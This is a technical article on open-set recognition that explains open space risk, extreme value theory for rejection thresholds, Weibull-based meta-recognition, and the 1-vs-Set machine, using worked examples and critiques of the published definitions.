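# Open space risk and extreme value calibration in open-set recognition

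## Recognising known classes among unknown ones, and the statistics of extremes

Open-set recognition is classification in which some inputs belong to none of the classes in the training data. The classifier has to reject those inputs as unknown and still classify the others correctly. Ordinary classifiers assume that every future input belongs to a class in the training data (the closed-set assumption), so a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry "cat" or "dog". The problem arose early in face recognition, because most people who walk past a camera are not on a watch list. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treated the watch-list task as the general case of identification, because a system performing it can both wrongly accept a stranger and wrongly reject someone on the list.

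*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) credits the first formal definition of open-set recognition to Walter Scheirer and colleagues. In 2013 they proposed measuring "open space risk", roughly the amount of space that a classifier labels as known although no training data lie near it. Much later work sets rejection thresholds with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Two other approaches offer their own guarantees. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds hold with a stated probability over the training sample, and conformal tests rank a new score among held-out scores from known classes.

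### One line across an endless plane

A known class has labelled training examples. An unknown class has none, and its members appear only after training. Geng and colleagues also distinguish classes that appear in training only as unsorted negative examples, and classes that have a description, such as a list of attributes, but no examples. In open-set recognition, the unknown classes have neither training examples of any kind nor a description.

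A classifier takes vectors of numbers as input, and it measures distances and draws boundaries in the space of all such vectors, called feature space. In a two-dimensional example, the training examples of class A form a round cloud about (−10, 0) and those of class B form a similar cloud about (10, 0), with no example much more than seven units from the centre of its cloud. A simple linear classifier for these data uses the first coordinate as its score, which measures support for B, and sets the threshold at zero, so it labels everything to the right of the vertical axis B and everything to the left A.

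This classifier is perfect by the usual measure, since its empirical risk, the average loss on the training examples (here the share that it mislabels), is zero. But it also assigns the point (1000, 0) to B, 990 units from the centre of B's cloud, with a score a hundred times that of a typical member. If a logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score $s$ into a probability, the centre of the cloud gets 0.99995 and the remote point gets a value that a computer rounds to 1, so confidence rises with distance from the training data. The accepted region, the part of feature space in which the classifier assigns some known class, is the whole plane apart from the dividing line, and the empirical risk does not penalise this.

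Deep networks have the same problem, because their last layer assigns the known classes probabilities that sum to one. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) point out that such a network always has a most likely class. They also doubt that a threshold on the network's uncertainty is enough, because "fooling" images get a high probability despite looking nothing like the predicted class.

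Besides confusing A with B, the classifier can now make two other errors. It can reject an input from a known class as unknown, which is a false rejection, or accept an input from an unknown class as known, which is a missed novelty. Accepting the whole plane avoids every false rejection but misses every novelty, and rejecting the whole plane does the reverse, so a useful classifier must accept only part of it. Held-out examples of A and B give an estimate of the false rejection rate, but the training set has no examples of unknown classes from which to estimate the rate of missed novelties. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, point out that cross-validation, the standard way to tune a classifier's settings, is usually unavailable for this reason. They conclude that a method should have as few settings as possible.

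### Rejecting the doubtful and rejecting the unknown

Classifiers that may decline to answer are much older than open-set recognition. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for them in 1957 and, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), related the error rate to the rejection rate. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. In the notation of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), slightly adapted, a classifier $h$ with an acceptance function $a(x)$, equal to 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones, has the expected cost

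$$R(h,a)=\int \sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\big[\ell(y,h(x))\,a(x)+c\,(1-a(x))\big]\,dx ,$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of answering $h(x)$ when the true label is $y$. One can minimise this separately at each $x$. The best available answer is the label with the largest posterior probability, and its expected cost is one minus that probability. Rejecting costs $c$. So the optimal rule, Chow's rule, is to reject whenever the largest posterior falls below $1-c$.

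With two classes and $c=0.2$, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Chow's rule is to answer B if the probability of B exceeds 0.8, answer A if it is below 0.2, and reject in between. On the plane, the logistic probability reaches 0.8 where the score equals $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The rule therefore rejects points in a vertical strip about 2.8 units wide around the boundary and accepts all others, including (1000, 0). It rejects a point such as (0.5, 5000) only because that point lies near the extended boundary line.

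Better probability estimates would not fix this, because the sum in the formula runs over the known labels. The posteriors of A and B therefore add up to one at every point, and the distribution $p$ assigns no probability to a third class. Chow's rule is optimal when there are no unknown classes. Geng and colleagues separate the two tasks for this reason, since methods with a reject option keep the closed-set assumption and reject inputs of low confidence.

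*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which covers inputs in the strip along the boundary, from novelty rejection, which covers inputs too dissimilar from the training data. Older papers also call the second kind distance rejection. Ambiguity can come from classes that truly overlap, or from a model too simple for the true boundary (a straight line where the classes meet in a curve), and more training data fixes neither. Novelty can come from a training set that leaves situations out, a broken sensor, a deliberately misleading input or a gradual drift in the data. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) adds rare objects to these causes. A rare member of B can lie as far from the cloud as a member of an unknown class, so a rule that uses only distance must treat the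 two alike.

A distance rule for the plane measures how far a new input lies from the centre of B's cloud and rejects the input if that distance exceeds some radius. The radius is hard to choose. One candidate is the largest distance in the training set. If the $n$ training examples and a new member of B are independent draws from the same distribution, and the centre is fixed in advance, each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the farthest out, so this radius rejects a new member of B with probability $1/(n+1)$. That is about 0.1% for 1,000 examples and about 2% for 50. It is the lowest nonzero rate that can be obtained by counting training examples. A smaller rate, or a graded score for inputs beyond the farthest training example, requires extrapolating past the data, which is the subject of extreme value theory.

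### Two theorems about extremes

The statistics of extremes began when Leonard Tippett, at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, noticed that a thread's weakest fibres determine its strength. Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* that he and the statistician R. A. Fisher then derived three possible limiting laws for the extremes of a sample. The result is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages.

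The exact distribution of a maximum is simple to write down. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from a distribution function $F$, and $M_n$ is the largest of them, then $P(M_n\le x)=F(x)^n$. This is little help when $F$ is unknown, since a small error in $F$ becomes a large one in the $n$-th power. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem gets round the difficulty by restricting the possible limits. If there are constants $a_n>0$ and $b_n$ such that

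$$P\!\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le z\right)\to G(z)\qquad (n\to\infty)$$

and $G$ is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its weight on one point, then $G$ belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family,

$$G(z)=\exp\!\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},\qquad 1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}>0 ,$$

with location $\mu$, scale $\sigma>0$ and shape $\xi$. At $\xi=0$ the formula takes its limiting form, $\exp(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma})$. The sign of the shape parameter separates three types, and a short calculation produces one example of each.

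| Type | Shape | Example of a parent distribution | What happens to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\xi=0$ | exponential, $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$ | $M_n-\ln n$ tends to the law $\exp(-e^{-z})$ |
| Fréchet | $\xi>0$ | heavy-tailed, $P(X>x)=1/x$ for $x\ge1$ | $M_n/n$ tends to the law $\exp(-1/z)$, $z>0$ |
| Reversed Weibull | $\xi<0$ | uniform on $[0,1]$ | $n(M_n-1)$ tends to the law $e^{z}$, $z\le0$ |

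For the exponential row, $P(M_n\le \ln n+z)=(1-e^{-z}/n)^n$, which tends to $\exp(-e^{-z})$; the limits in the other rows are derived similarly. The reversed Weibull is the type for data with a finite upper endpoint. Vignotto and Engelke write it as $\exp\{-((b^*-z)/\sigma)^{\alpha}\}$ for $z<b^*$ and 1 for $z\ge b^*$, where $b^*$ is the endpoint and $\alpha=-1/\xi$.

To fit a GEV curve one needs many maxima, so one must cut the sample into blocks and keep a single value from each. The other theorem wastes less. Choose a high threshold $u$ and look at all the values that exceed it. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, under the same conditions and as $u$ approaches the upper end of the distribution, the excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

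$$P(X-u\le y\mid X>u)\approx H(y)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},\qquad y>0,\quad 1+\frac{\xi y}{\tilde\sigma}>0 .$$

The shape $\xi$ is the same as before and $\tilde\sigma=\sigma+\xi(u-\mu)$; at $\xi=0$ the curve is the exponential $1-e^{-y/\tilde\sigma}$. One can therefore recover the parameters of the GEV law from a Pareto fit to every observation above a threshold. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, also uses this link. If $k$ of the $n$ values exceed $u$, the estimate for the far tail is $P(X>u+y)\approx \frac{k}{n}\,(1-H(y))$.

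The theorems are useful because they don't require knowing $F$. Two distributions with quite different bulks can share the same kind of tail, and a fit to the tail ignores the rest. But several conditions must hold. The draws must be independent and come from one distribution, which frames from a single video clearly violate. Sagar and colleagues warn that the standard results may not apply to correlated variables, and that for independent variables with differing distributions the limit need not be any of the three types. A non-degenerate limit must also exist. This is the mildest condition, since Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, gives a method for the upper tail under a requirement that all common continuous distributions meet, though some discrete ones, such as the Poisson, have no such limit. The sample must be large, because both theorems describe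 limits and the speed of convergence varies with the parent distribution. Finally, the tail must be a small part of the sample. Vignotto and Engelke state this for their own estimator as $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$, meaning that the number of tail values grows without bound while their share of the sample shrinks to zero.

### A Weibull curve as a rejection score

Open-set methods mostly fit neither of the two curves above. They fit an ordinary Weibull distribution, which for a distance $d$ beyond a shift $\tau$ has the form

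$$F(d)=1-\exp\!\left\{-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right\},\qquad d>\tau ,$$

and equals zero below the shift. The recipe has four steps. Compute the centre of the class, measure the distance of every training example from it, keep the largest distances, and choose $\tau$, the scale $\lambda$ and the shape $\kappa$ to fit them. For a new input, $F(d)$ is then the rejection score and $1-F(d)$ the degree of membership.

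Suppose B has 1,000 training examples, 20 of them lie more than 5 units from the centre, and the fit to those 20 gives shift 5, scale 2 and shape 3. An input at distance 7 has the ratio $(7-5)/2=1$, so its score is $1-e^{-1}=0.63$. At distance 8 the ratio is 1.5, its cube is 3.375, and the score is 0.97. At distance 6 the score is 0.12. A rejection threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a radius of 7.88, so B's region shrinks from half the infinite plane to a disc of about 195 square units, and the point (1000, 0) is now classed as unknown.

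The value 0.63 is the fraction of B's tail members, those beyond 5 units, that lie within 7 units under this fit. The other 37% lie farther out, and since the tail holds 2% of the class, they make up about 0.7% of all members. The threshold at 0.95 would wrongly reject about one member in a thousand, if the fit is right. The calculation uses no data from unknown classes, so 0.63 is not the probability that the input is unknown. If an unknown class lies 6 units from B's centre, the classifier accepts all of it, however good the fit.

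The two theorems do not guarantee that a Weibull with shape 3 will fit large distances, though it may well follow the data closely. An ordinary Weibull is the limit law for minima of values with a finite lower bound, the mirror image of the reversed Weibull for maxima. For the largest distances in a sample, the appropriate law is a generalized Pareto, which agrees with the Weibull only in the exponential case, $\kappa=1$. Zhang and Patel (2017), in *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, fitted a generalized Pareto to the largest reconstruction errors so that they could reject inputs that the training examples of a class reconstruct badly. They chose it over a GEV because a GEV fit would have required them to split the data into segments and model the maximum of each.

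### Meta-recognition and the size of the tail

The use of the Weibull distribution goes back to *Meta-Recognition* (2010), in which Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues asked whether scores alone can reveal that a recognition system has just made a mistake. The system compares an input with a gallery of stored items and returns a similarity score for each. At most one score belongs to a true match, and the rest are non-matches. Because a single input gives many non-match scores but no usable sample of match scores, Scheirer and colleagues treated the question as a test for outliers, with the null hypothesis that the top score is another non-match.

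The procedure sorts the scores, keeps the $n$ largest, and fits a Weibull distribution to all of these except the top one, since a true match would distort the fit. It declares the recognition a success if the fitted cumulative distribution function exceeds a threshold $\delta$ at the top score. Reported performance is good with $\delta=1-10^{-8}$, but this value works as a tuned cut-off and should not be read literally, because a few dozen scores cannot establish a probability of one in a hundred million.

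Shi and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had already fitted generalized Pareto curves to the genuine and impostor scores of a biometric verification system. Scheirer and colleagues introduced a separate fit for each input and an argument for why extreme value theory should apply. They concede that taking values from a tail is not reason enough. Instead, they imagine the gallery divided into "portfolios", each with its own best score. The highest scores overall are then the best of these maxima, and maxima follow the first theorem. If scores are bounded, as most similarity scores are, the limit is of Weibull type. They also relax independence to exchangeability, under which the order of the scores carries no information, but the limit may then be a mixture of extreme value laws.

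The weak step is treating the highest scores in a list as portfolio maxima, since two of them may fall in the same portfolio, and then only one is a maximum. Vignotto and Engelke object to a later classifier, the Extreme Value Machine, because a fit to the $k$ largest values is a threshold method and so falls under the second theorem. The same objection applies here. The Weibull still did well in practice. On scores from two face recognition algorithms, it was clearly more accurate than the general GEV curve and close to the reversed Weibull, though the comparison left out the generalized Pareto. On a face data set with 1,204 trials, of which the recognition system got 935 right, the test reached an equal error rate (the point at which false predictions of success and of failure are equally frequent) of about 10%, against 20% for a plain threshold on the score. These rates are for predicting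 wrong top matches from any cause, so they don't measure how often the test misses novelties.

In meta-recognition the curve describes non-matches, so an outlier suggests a correct match. Later open-set methods instead fit the curve to a known class's own distances, which makes an outlier a candidate for rejection. libMR, a C++ library with a Python wrapper by Terrance Boult, Scheirer and others, supports both uses. It has separate functions for scores where larger is better and where smaller is better, and according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it keeps track of the shifts and sign changes that are easy to get wrong by hand. The developers stopped pursuing a patent and released it under a permissive licence. According to the notes to the code that Bendale and Boult published with their paper, its Weibull fits differ slightly from MATLAB's, so reimplementations may not reproduce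 published thresholds exactly.

Meta-recognition leaves only one setting to the user, the tail size, which is the number of extreme values used in the fit. Scheirer and colleagues call it very important for accuracy. With too many values, the fit describes the bulk of the data, where the extreme value theorems don't apply, and with too few, the estimated shape depends heavily on chance. When a generalized Pareto distribution is fitted to $k$ values from a tail that is truly exponential, the standard error of the estimated $\xi$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.22 with 20 values and 0.07 with 200. A fit to 20 values can therefore easily mistake an exponential tail for one with a finite end or for a heavy one, which changes the radius that corresponds to a very small false rejection rate. Bendale and Boult used 20 values. For one image class, these were the 20 largest of 1,224 distances,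 or 1.6%, which keeps the tail small as required but provides very little data for the fit.

Scheirer and colleagues used much larger tails. Their best tail for the face data above held 200 scores, 17% of the total. In an object recognition test they tried sizes from 5% to 40%, and in image retrieval they fitted 25 scores, half of the total. Half of a sample is not a tail in the sense of either theorem, so the limit $k/n\to0$ does not explain why those fits were useful.

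Statisticians have no settled method for choosing the threshold. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) lists the choice among the field's open problems, and *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) suggests that the right threshold may depend on the purpose, with one choice for estimating a particular quantity and another for a model meant for general use. An open-set classifier is meant to avoid both rejecting known classes and accepting unknown ones, but only the false rejections show up in its training data. A designer can check whether a tail of 20 or of 200 gives the intended rate of false rejections on held-out members of B, but how many novelties each would let through depends on where the unknown classes lie.

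## The 1-vs-Set machine and the definition of open space risk

Open space risk is a way to penalise a classifier without knowing where the unknown classes lie. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave a formula for this risk and built the 1-vs-Set machine to keep it low. The machine confines a known class between two parallel planes. Later methods adopted the definition, sometimes in a different form.

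### From indifference to a ratio of volumes

Ideally, a classifier would minimise its expected loss over the joint distribution of inputs and labels it will meet. That distribution is unknown, so the usual substitute is the empirical risk. Scheirer and colleagues point out that the designer also knows the positions of the positive training examples, meaning those of the class of interest. Open space is the region far from known data, where there is no good basis for assigning the class. Defining it as everything outside the class's true region would require finding that region, which they note is the recognition problem itself.

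To put a number on the risk they invoke the principle of indifference, citing John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). It recommends giving alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. In open space, then, every label is equally likely at every point. But a constant density over an infinite space cannot integrate to one. They therefore imagine a large ball $S_o$ that contains both the open space $\mathcal O$ and all the positive training examples, and take probability to be proportional to volume. With $f(x)=1$ where the classifier accepts the class and $f(x)=0$ elsewhere, the open space risk is

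$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

The denominator is the accepted volume, including the part near the data, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a classifier that accepts only the neighbourhood of its training examples, and undefined (0/0) for one that rejects everything. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as "only one theoretical possibility". It contains no costs, class densities or prior probabilities, and they note that adding these would require further assumptions about unseen classes.

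Open-set recognition, on their definition, means finding the function $f$ that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal E}(f),$$

where $R_{\mathcal E}$ is the empirical risk and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. The user may add hard constraints, for instance a minimum share of positive training examples that $f$ must accept or a maximum share of negative ones that it may accept. Some pairs of constraints have no solution. Since both shares come from training examples, a limit on false acceptances covers only the negative classes in the training set, and unknown classes enter the problem through $R_{\mathcal O}$ alone.

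The same paper introduced openness, a number for how incomplete the training classes are:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}} ,$$

where the three counts are the classes used in training, the classes that occur in testing and the classes that the system has to identify. If 12 people are enrolled in a face recognition system and 94 turn up, openness is $1-\sqrt{24/106}$, or 52%. The square root only makes the number grow more gradually. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can go negative. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes it gives −0.05. They replaced $N_{\text{target}}$ by $N_{\text{train}}$, which gives 0.11 in the same case.

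The target count is also a problem in the original experiments. Scheirer and colleagues report an openness of 42% for a test with 88 classes, one of them positive, and 30 negative classes in training. The formula gives 42% only if all 88 classes count as targets and the positive class does not count as a training class. With a single target class, it gives 18%. Openness also ignores geometry, so an unknown class raises it by the same amount whether it overlaps a known class or lies a thousand units away.

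### A half-space, a slab and the missing zero

The classifier that Scheirer and colleagues set out to repair is the support vector machine (SVM). In its linear form an SVM finds the plane that separates positive from negative examples with the widest margin, and it labels everything on one side positive. They measure its open space risk with two concentric balls. The inner ball $S_y$, of radius $r_y$, contains the training data, and the outer ball $S_o$ has a much larger radius $r_o$. Open space is the shell between them. If the SVM accepts a half-space $h$ whose edge passes through the common centre, it accepts half of each ball. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so

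$$R(f)=1-\frac{\operatorname{vol}(S_y\cap h)}{\operatorname{vol}(S_o\cap h)}=1-\left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^{d},$$

which tends to 1 as the outer ball grows. Almost everything the SVM accepts is open space.

The simplest fix is to add a second plane parallel to the first and accept only the slab between them. Scheirer and colleagues consider a slab of fixed thickness that does not pass through the centre of the surrounding ball. They cite a theorem of Lévy and Pellegrino that the slab's share of the ball tends to zero as the ball's radius grows, and conclude that its open space risk is zero.

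The paper's own ratio does not give a thin slab an open space risk near zero. The paper has no numerical example, but a two-dimensional case shows the problem. Let the inner radius $r_y$ be 1 and the outer radius $r_o$ be 10. A half-plane through the centre accepts an area of 157, of which 1.6 lies in the inner disc, so its risk is 0.99. A slab of width 0.1 beside the centre accepts a strip about 20 units long, of which about 2 units lie in the inner disc, so its risk is about 0.90. In $d$ dimensions the thin slab's risk is about $1-(r_y/r_o)^{d-1}$, which also tends to 1 as $r_o/r_y$ grows. The slab's risk is near zero only if one divides by the volume of the whole ball instead of the accepted volume.

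| Accepted region | Open part ÷ accepted area | As $r_o$ grows | Open part ÷ whole outer disc | As $r_o$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane through the centre | 0.99 | tends to 1 | 0.495 | tends to 0.5 |
| Slab of width 0.1 beside the centre | 0.90 | tends to 1 | 0.006 | tends to 0 |
| Disc of radius 2 about the centre | 0.75 | stays at 0.75 | 0.03 | tends to 0 |

The choice of denominator changes what the ratio measures. If unknown inputs were spread evenly through the outer ball, dividing by the volume of the whole ball would give roughly the rate of missed novelties, and a slab in an enormous ball would be nearly safe. Dividing by the accepted volume gives the share of the accepted region that has no data near it, which for a slab is nearly all of it. Later work uses both denominators. The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) describes the risk in words as accepted open space relative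 to the total space. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) keeps the accepted volume as the denominator, as does *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng and Pasquali, 2024), which pools the accepted regions of all known classes.

Even with the more favourable denominator, the outer ball must be very large when there are many features. One of the image descriptors in the 2013 object recognition tests had 3,780 dimensions, and in so many dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. If the ball has radius 10, a slab of thickness 1 with one face through the centre contains almost the entire half-ball, and less than a billionth of the ball's volume lies beyond it. For the slab's share to fall to 1%, the radius must be about 2,450 times the thickness. With the paper's own denominator, an outer ball only 1% wider than the inner one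 puts the risk of both the half-space and the thin slab within $10^{-16}$ of 1.

### How the machine places its two planes

Because every thin slab looks alike in a large enough ball, Scheirer and colleagues switch to a formula based on thickness. Call the near plane $A$ and the far plane $\Omega$, and measure distances along the SVM's score. Let $\delta^+$ be the thickness of the thinnest slab that holds all the positive training data, and let $w$ be the distance between the two planes divided by $\delta^+$. The slab risk is then

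$$R_{\text{slab}}=w+\frac{1}{w}+\omega_A\,p_A+\omega_\Omega\,p_\Omega .$$

The first term represents overgeneralisation and grows as the slab gets thicker, while the second represents overspecialisation and grows as the slab gets thinner. In the other two terms, $\omega_A$ and $\omega_\Omega$ are the margin spaces around the planes, and $p_A$ and $p_\Omega$ are weights called pressures. The user sets the pressures because, according to the paper, only the user can predict how open the problem is.

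The sum of the first two terms, $w+1/w$, has a minimum of 2 at $w=1$. It equals 2.5 both for a slab twice as thick as the data and for a slab half as thick. The formula thus bears little resemblance to the volume ratio it replaces. It cannot reach zero, it does not include the outer ball, and its second term discourages false rejections, which belong in the empirical risk rather than in a measure of open space.

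Training begins with an ordinary linear SVM. The program scores the training examples, sorts the scores, and starts from two planes that just enclose the positive examples. A greedy search then moves each plane inwards or outwards, one score at a time, as long as this lowers the slab risk plus $\lambda_r$ times the empirical risk. For the empirical risk, Scheirer and colleagues prefer the inverse of the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that are accepted). Finally, the pressures shift each plane from the score where the search left it. If no training example lies beyond the far plane, which is common, the program moves that plane outwards by $p_\Omega$ times $\delta^+$.

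The default for $p_\Omega$ is 4, so this last step is large. Take the two clouds from the earlier example, with B centred at (10, 0) and its members' first coordinates running from about 3 to 17. The search stays at $w=1$, where the slab contains all of B and none of A. The refinement then moves the far plane from 17 to 73, which makes the slab about five times as thick as the class and raises $w+1/w$ from 2 to about 5.2. The machine now rejects (1000, 0), which the plain SVM accepted, but it accepts (70, 0). It also accepts (10, 5000), because the slab is unbounded in the directions parallel to its planes. Scheirer and colleagues chose the default pressures to increase generalisation. They also report that results were typically better when the near plane moved in and the far plane moved out.

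### Objects and faces

In the main experiment, Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs from Caltech 256 and tested them on positive images from the same collection and negative images from ImageNet. They took the test negatives from a different collection to avoid a known bias, in which a classifier learns only what negatives look like in one data set. They drew two sets of classes at random and made each class the positive one in turn, five times over.

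| | 88 classes | 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 70 | 30 |
| Negative training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Positive test images | 30 | 30 |
| Negative test images | 435 | 6,330 |

They scored the results by F-measure because accuracy is uninformative when negatives far outnumber positives. A classifier that finds one of 100 positives and accepts none of 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate, but its F-measure is 0.02. They compared the methods class by class with paired t-tests, using two kinds of image feature. The machine had two versions, one built on an ordinary two-class SVM and one on a one-class SVM, which trains only on positive examples. Both had significantly higher F-measures than the plain linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The two-class version also beat SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, whose boundaries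 can be curved, again in all but one comparison.

The size of the gain is harder to judge. The two-class machine beats the linear SVM in all 25 classes plotted, but these are the classes on which the machine scored highest. At an openness of 82%, with only three negative classes in training, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM. That reduction is about 21% of the negative test images if the figure covers one pass through the 88 classes (38,280 images), or 4% if it covers five (191,400 images). The t-tests also treat the trials as independent, although the five rounds reuse the same classes and draw on the same pool of images.

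Scheirer and colleagues tested face recognition on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. They enrolled the 12 people with at least 50 images each and added up to 82 impostors. With no impostors, all the classifiers did well and scored about the same. As openness rose from 24% to 52%, a large gap appeared between the 1-vs-Set machine and the linear SVM, and it was significant at every open setting.

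The comparison does not show which plane produced the improvement. The 1-vs-Set machine moves its near plane towards the positive examples, which by itself reduces false acceptances. Raising a plain SVM's threshold would do the same, but the SVMs in these tests used default settings. Scheirer and colleagues found that the far plane affected the F-measure when they varied the two pressures separately, but they did not test a plain SVM with a retuned threshold.

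Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, came closer to such a test. They compared ten methods on newsgroup posts and Amazon reviews, including the 1-vs-Set machine with its default settings and a linear SVM that rejected a document when its highest class probability fell below 0.5. With only two of ten newsgroups known, the 1-vs-Set machine had the best average F-measure, 0.678, against 0.246 for the linear SVM. The SVM scored higher with half the newsgroups known, 0.722 to 0.671, and with three quarters known, 0.784 to 0.659. Overall, it scored higher than the 1-vs-Set machine in 15 of the 21 settings with unknown topics. The slab helped most when very few classes were known, which agrees with the 2013 finding that its advantage grows with openness.

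### What counts as far

$R_{\mathcal O}$ depends on the radius of the outer ball, which nothing in a recognition problem determines. For the half-plane with an inner radius of 1, an outer radius of 2 gives a risk of 0.75 and an outer radius of 100 gives 0.9999. For the slab, the same radii give about 0.5 and 0.99. For a bounded region, the risk stops changing once the outer ball contains the whole region.

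The definition of "near" matters just as much. According to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, the difficulty in using the theory is how to define $\mathcal O$ and get a risk that one can compute. The shell argument uses one ball around all the training data. In 2014 Scheirer and colleagues changed this to small balls $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$, one around each training example $x_i$:

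$$\mathcal O=S_o-\bigcup_i B_r(x_i).$$

Bendale and Boult (2014) adopted the same definition in *Towards Open World Recognition* and placed the balls around positive examples. They also let $f$ be a graded score, in which case the integrals weight each point by its score rather than measuring volume alone.

The disc of radius 7.88 that the Weibull fit produced for class B illustrates the effect. If everything within 8 units of B's centre counts as near, the disc has no open space risk. If the limit is 7 units, the risk is 0.21. With balls of radius 0.1 around B's 1,000 training examples, the near region covers at most 31 of the disc's 195 square units, so the risk is at least 0.84. The classifier and the data are the same in all three cases. In the last case, accepting only the small balls would reduce the risk to zero but reject many true members of B. Bendale and Boult warn of this for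 their own theorems, under which a threshold with zero open space risk exists but the classifier may hardly generalise at that threshold.

Fei and Liu define open space as everything outside a ball around the centre of the class, and their classifier accepts exactly that ball. By definition, it accepts no open space, whatever the radius, so the method depends entirely on estimating the radius well from the data.

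### From minimal risk to finite risk

Fei and Liu objected that the 1-vs-Set machine's slab still labels an infinite area as positive, and *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) repeats the objection. It concerns the volume of that area, not the 2013 ratio, which can never exceed 1, and it leads to a different standard. In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016, revised 2019), Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues ask that the region where the classifier accepts a known class be bounded, and they describe the result as a finite risk of the unknown. Boult and Rocha co-wrote both this paper and the 2013 one.

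The ratio that fits this standard divides by the accepted volume near the data. In the example with radii 1 and 10, it is 99 for the half-plane, about 9 for the slab and 3 for the disc of radius 2. As the outer circle grows, the ratios for the half-plane and the slab increase without limit, while the disc's stays at 3. A slab therefore fails the test, and every bounded region that includes some space near the data passes.

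This standard avoids two of the difficulties above. Nobody has to choose an outer ball, and because the near region is itself bounded, its exact size cannot turn a finite risk into an infinite one. One can also prove that a classifier meets the standard. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, Mendes Júnior and colleagues show that boundedness depends on the sign of the bias term. For deep networks, however, *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) calls it almost impossible to restrict open space to a bounded region. Its method instead limits open space indirectly, through the distance between a class's examples and learned points that represent everything outside the class.

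But the standard is easy to meet. The 2013 objective was to make open space risk as small as the empirical risk allowed, whereas a disc of radius one million around B's centre now passes just as the disc of radius 7.88 does. Fei and Liu's results show that a classifier with bounded regions can still accept most unknown documents. They trained their classifier on two newsgroups, one about the X Window system and one about motorcycles, and tested it on ten. By their account, its accepted regions are essentially balls, with no open space risk on their definition, but it recognised only 17% of the documents from unknown groups as unknown. When a newsgroup about Microsoft Windows replaced the one about motorcycles, the figure rose to 51%, because a negative class close to the positive one forces a tighter radius.

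In many applications, the inputs themselves are also bounded. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and software often scales image and text features to a fixed length. The part of a slab or half-space that inputs can reach is therefore bounded too.

### Volume in which coordinates

To justify measuring probability by volume, Scheirer and colleagues cite a paper by Nicholas Shackel on Bertrand's paradox, the best-known difficulty for the principle of indifference. Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are picked evenly along the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is picked evenly, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked evenly over the disc. The principle gives no answer until someone chooses which quantity to treat as evenly distributed,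 which for open space risk means choosing the coordinates in which volume is measured.

Stretching an axis multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the volume ratio for a given pair of regions stays the same. But stretching also turns balls into ellipsoids, which changes which points count as near a training example. If the second coordinate is recorded in units ten times smaller, a new ball of radius 1 around a training example reaches only 0.1 of the old units in that direction, so some points that used to be near are now far. A bounded region stays bounded under any stretching or rotation.

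Dropping coordinates does more damage. Bendale and Boult prove that under a linear transformation, including a projection to fewer dimensions, limiting open space risk in the new space also limits it in the original one. They add that when the risk in the new space is above zero, the risk in the original may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions lost. For example, a disc in a projected plane corresponds to an infinite tube in the original three dimensions. The tube's volume is finite in their proof only because the outer ball cuts it off, so the tube fails the standard of Mendes Júnior and colleagues.

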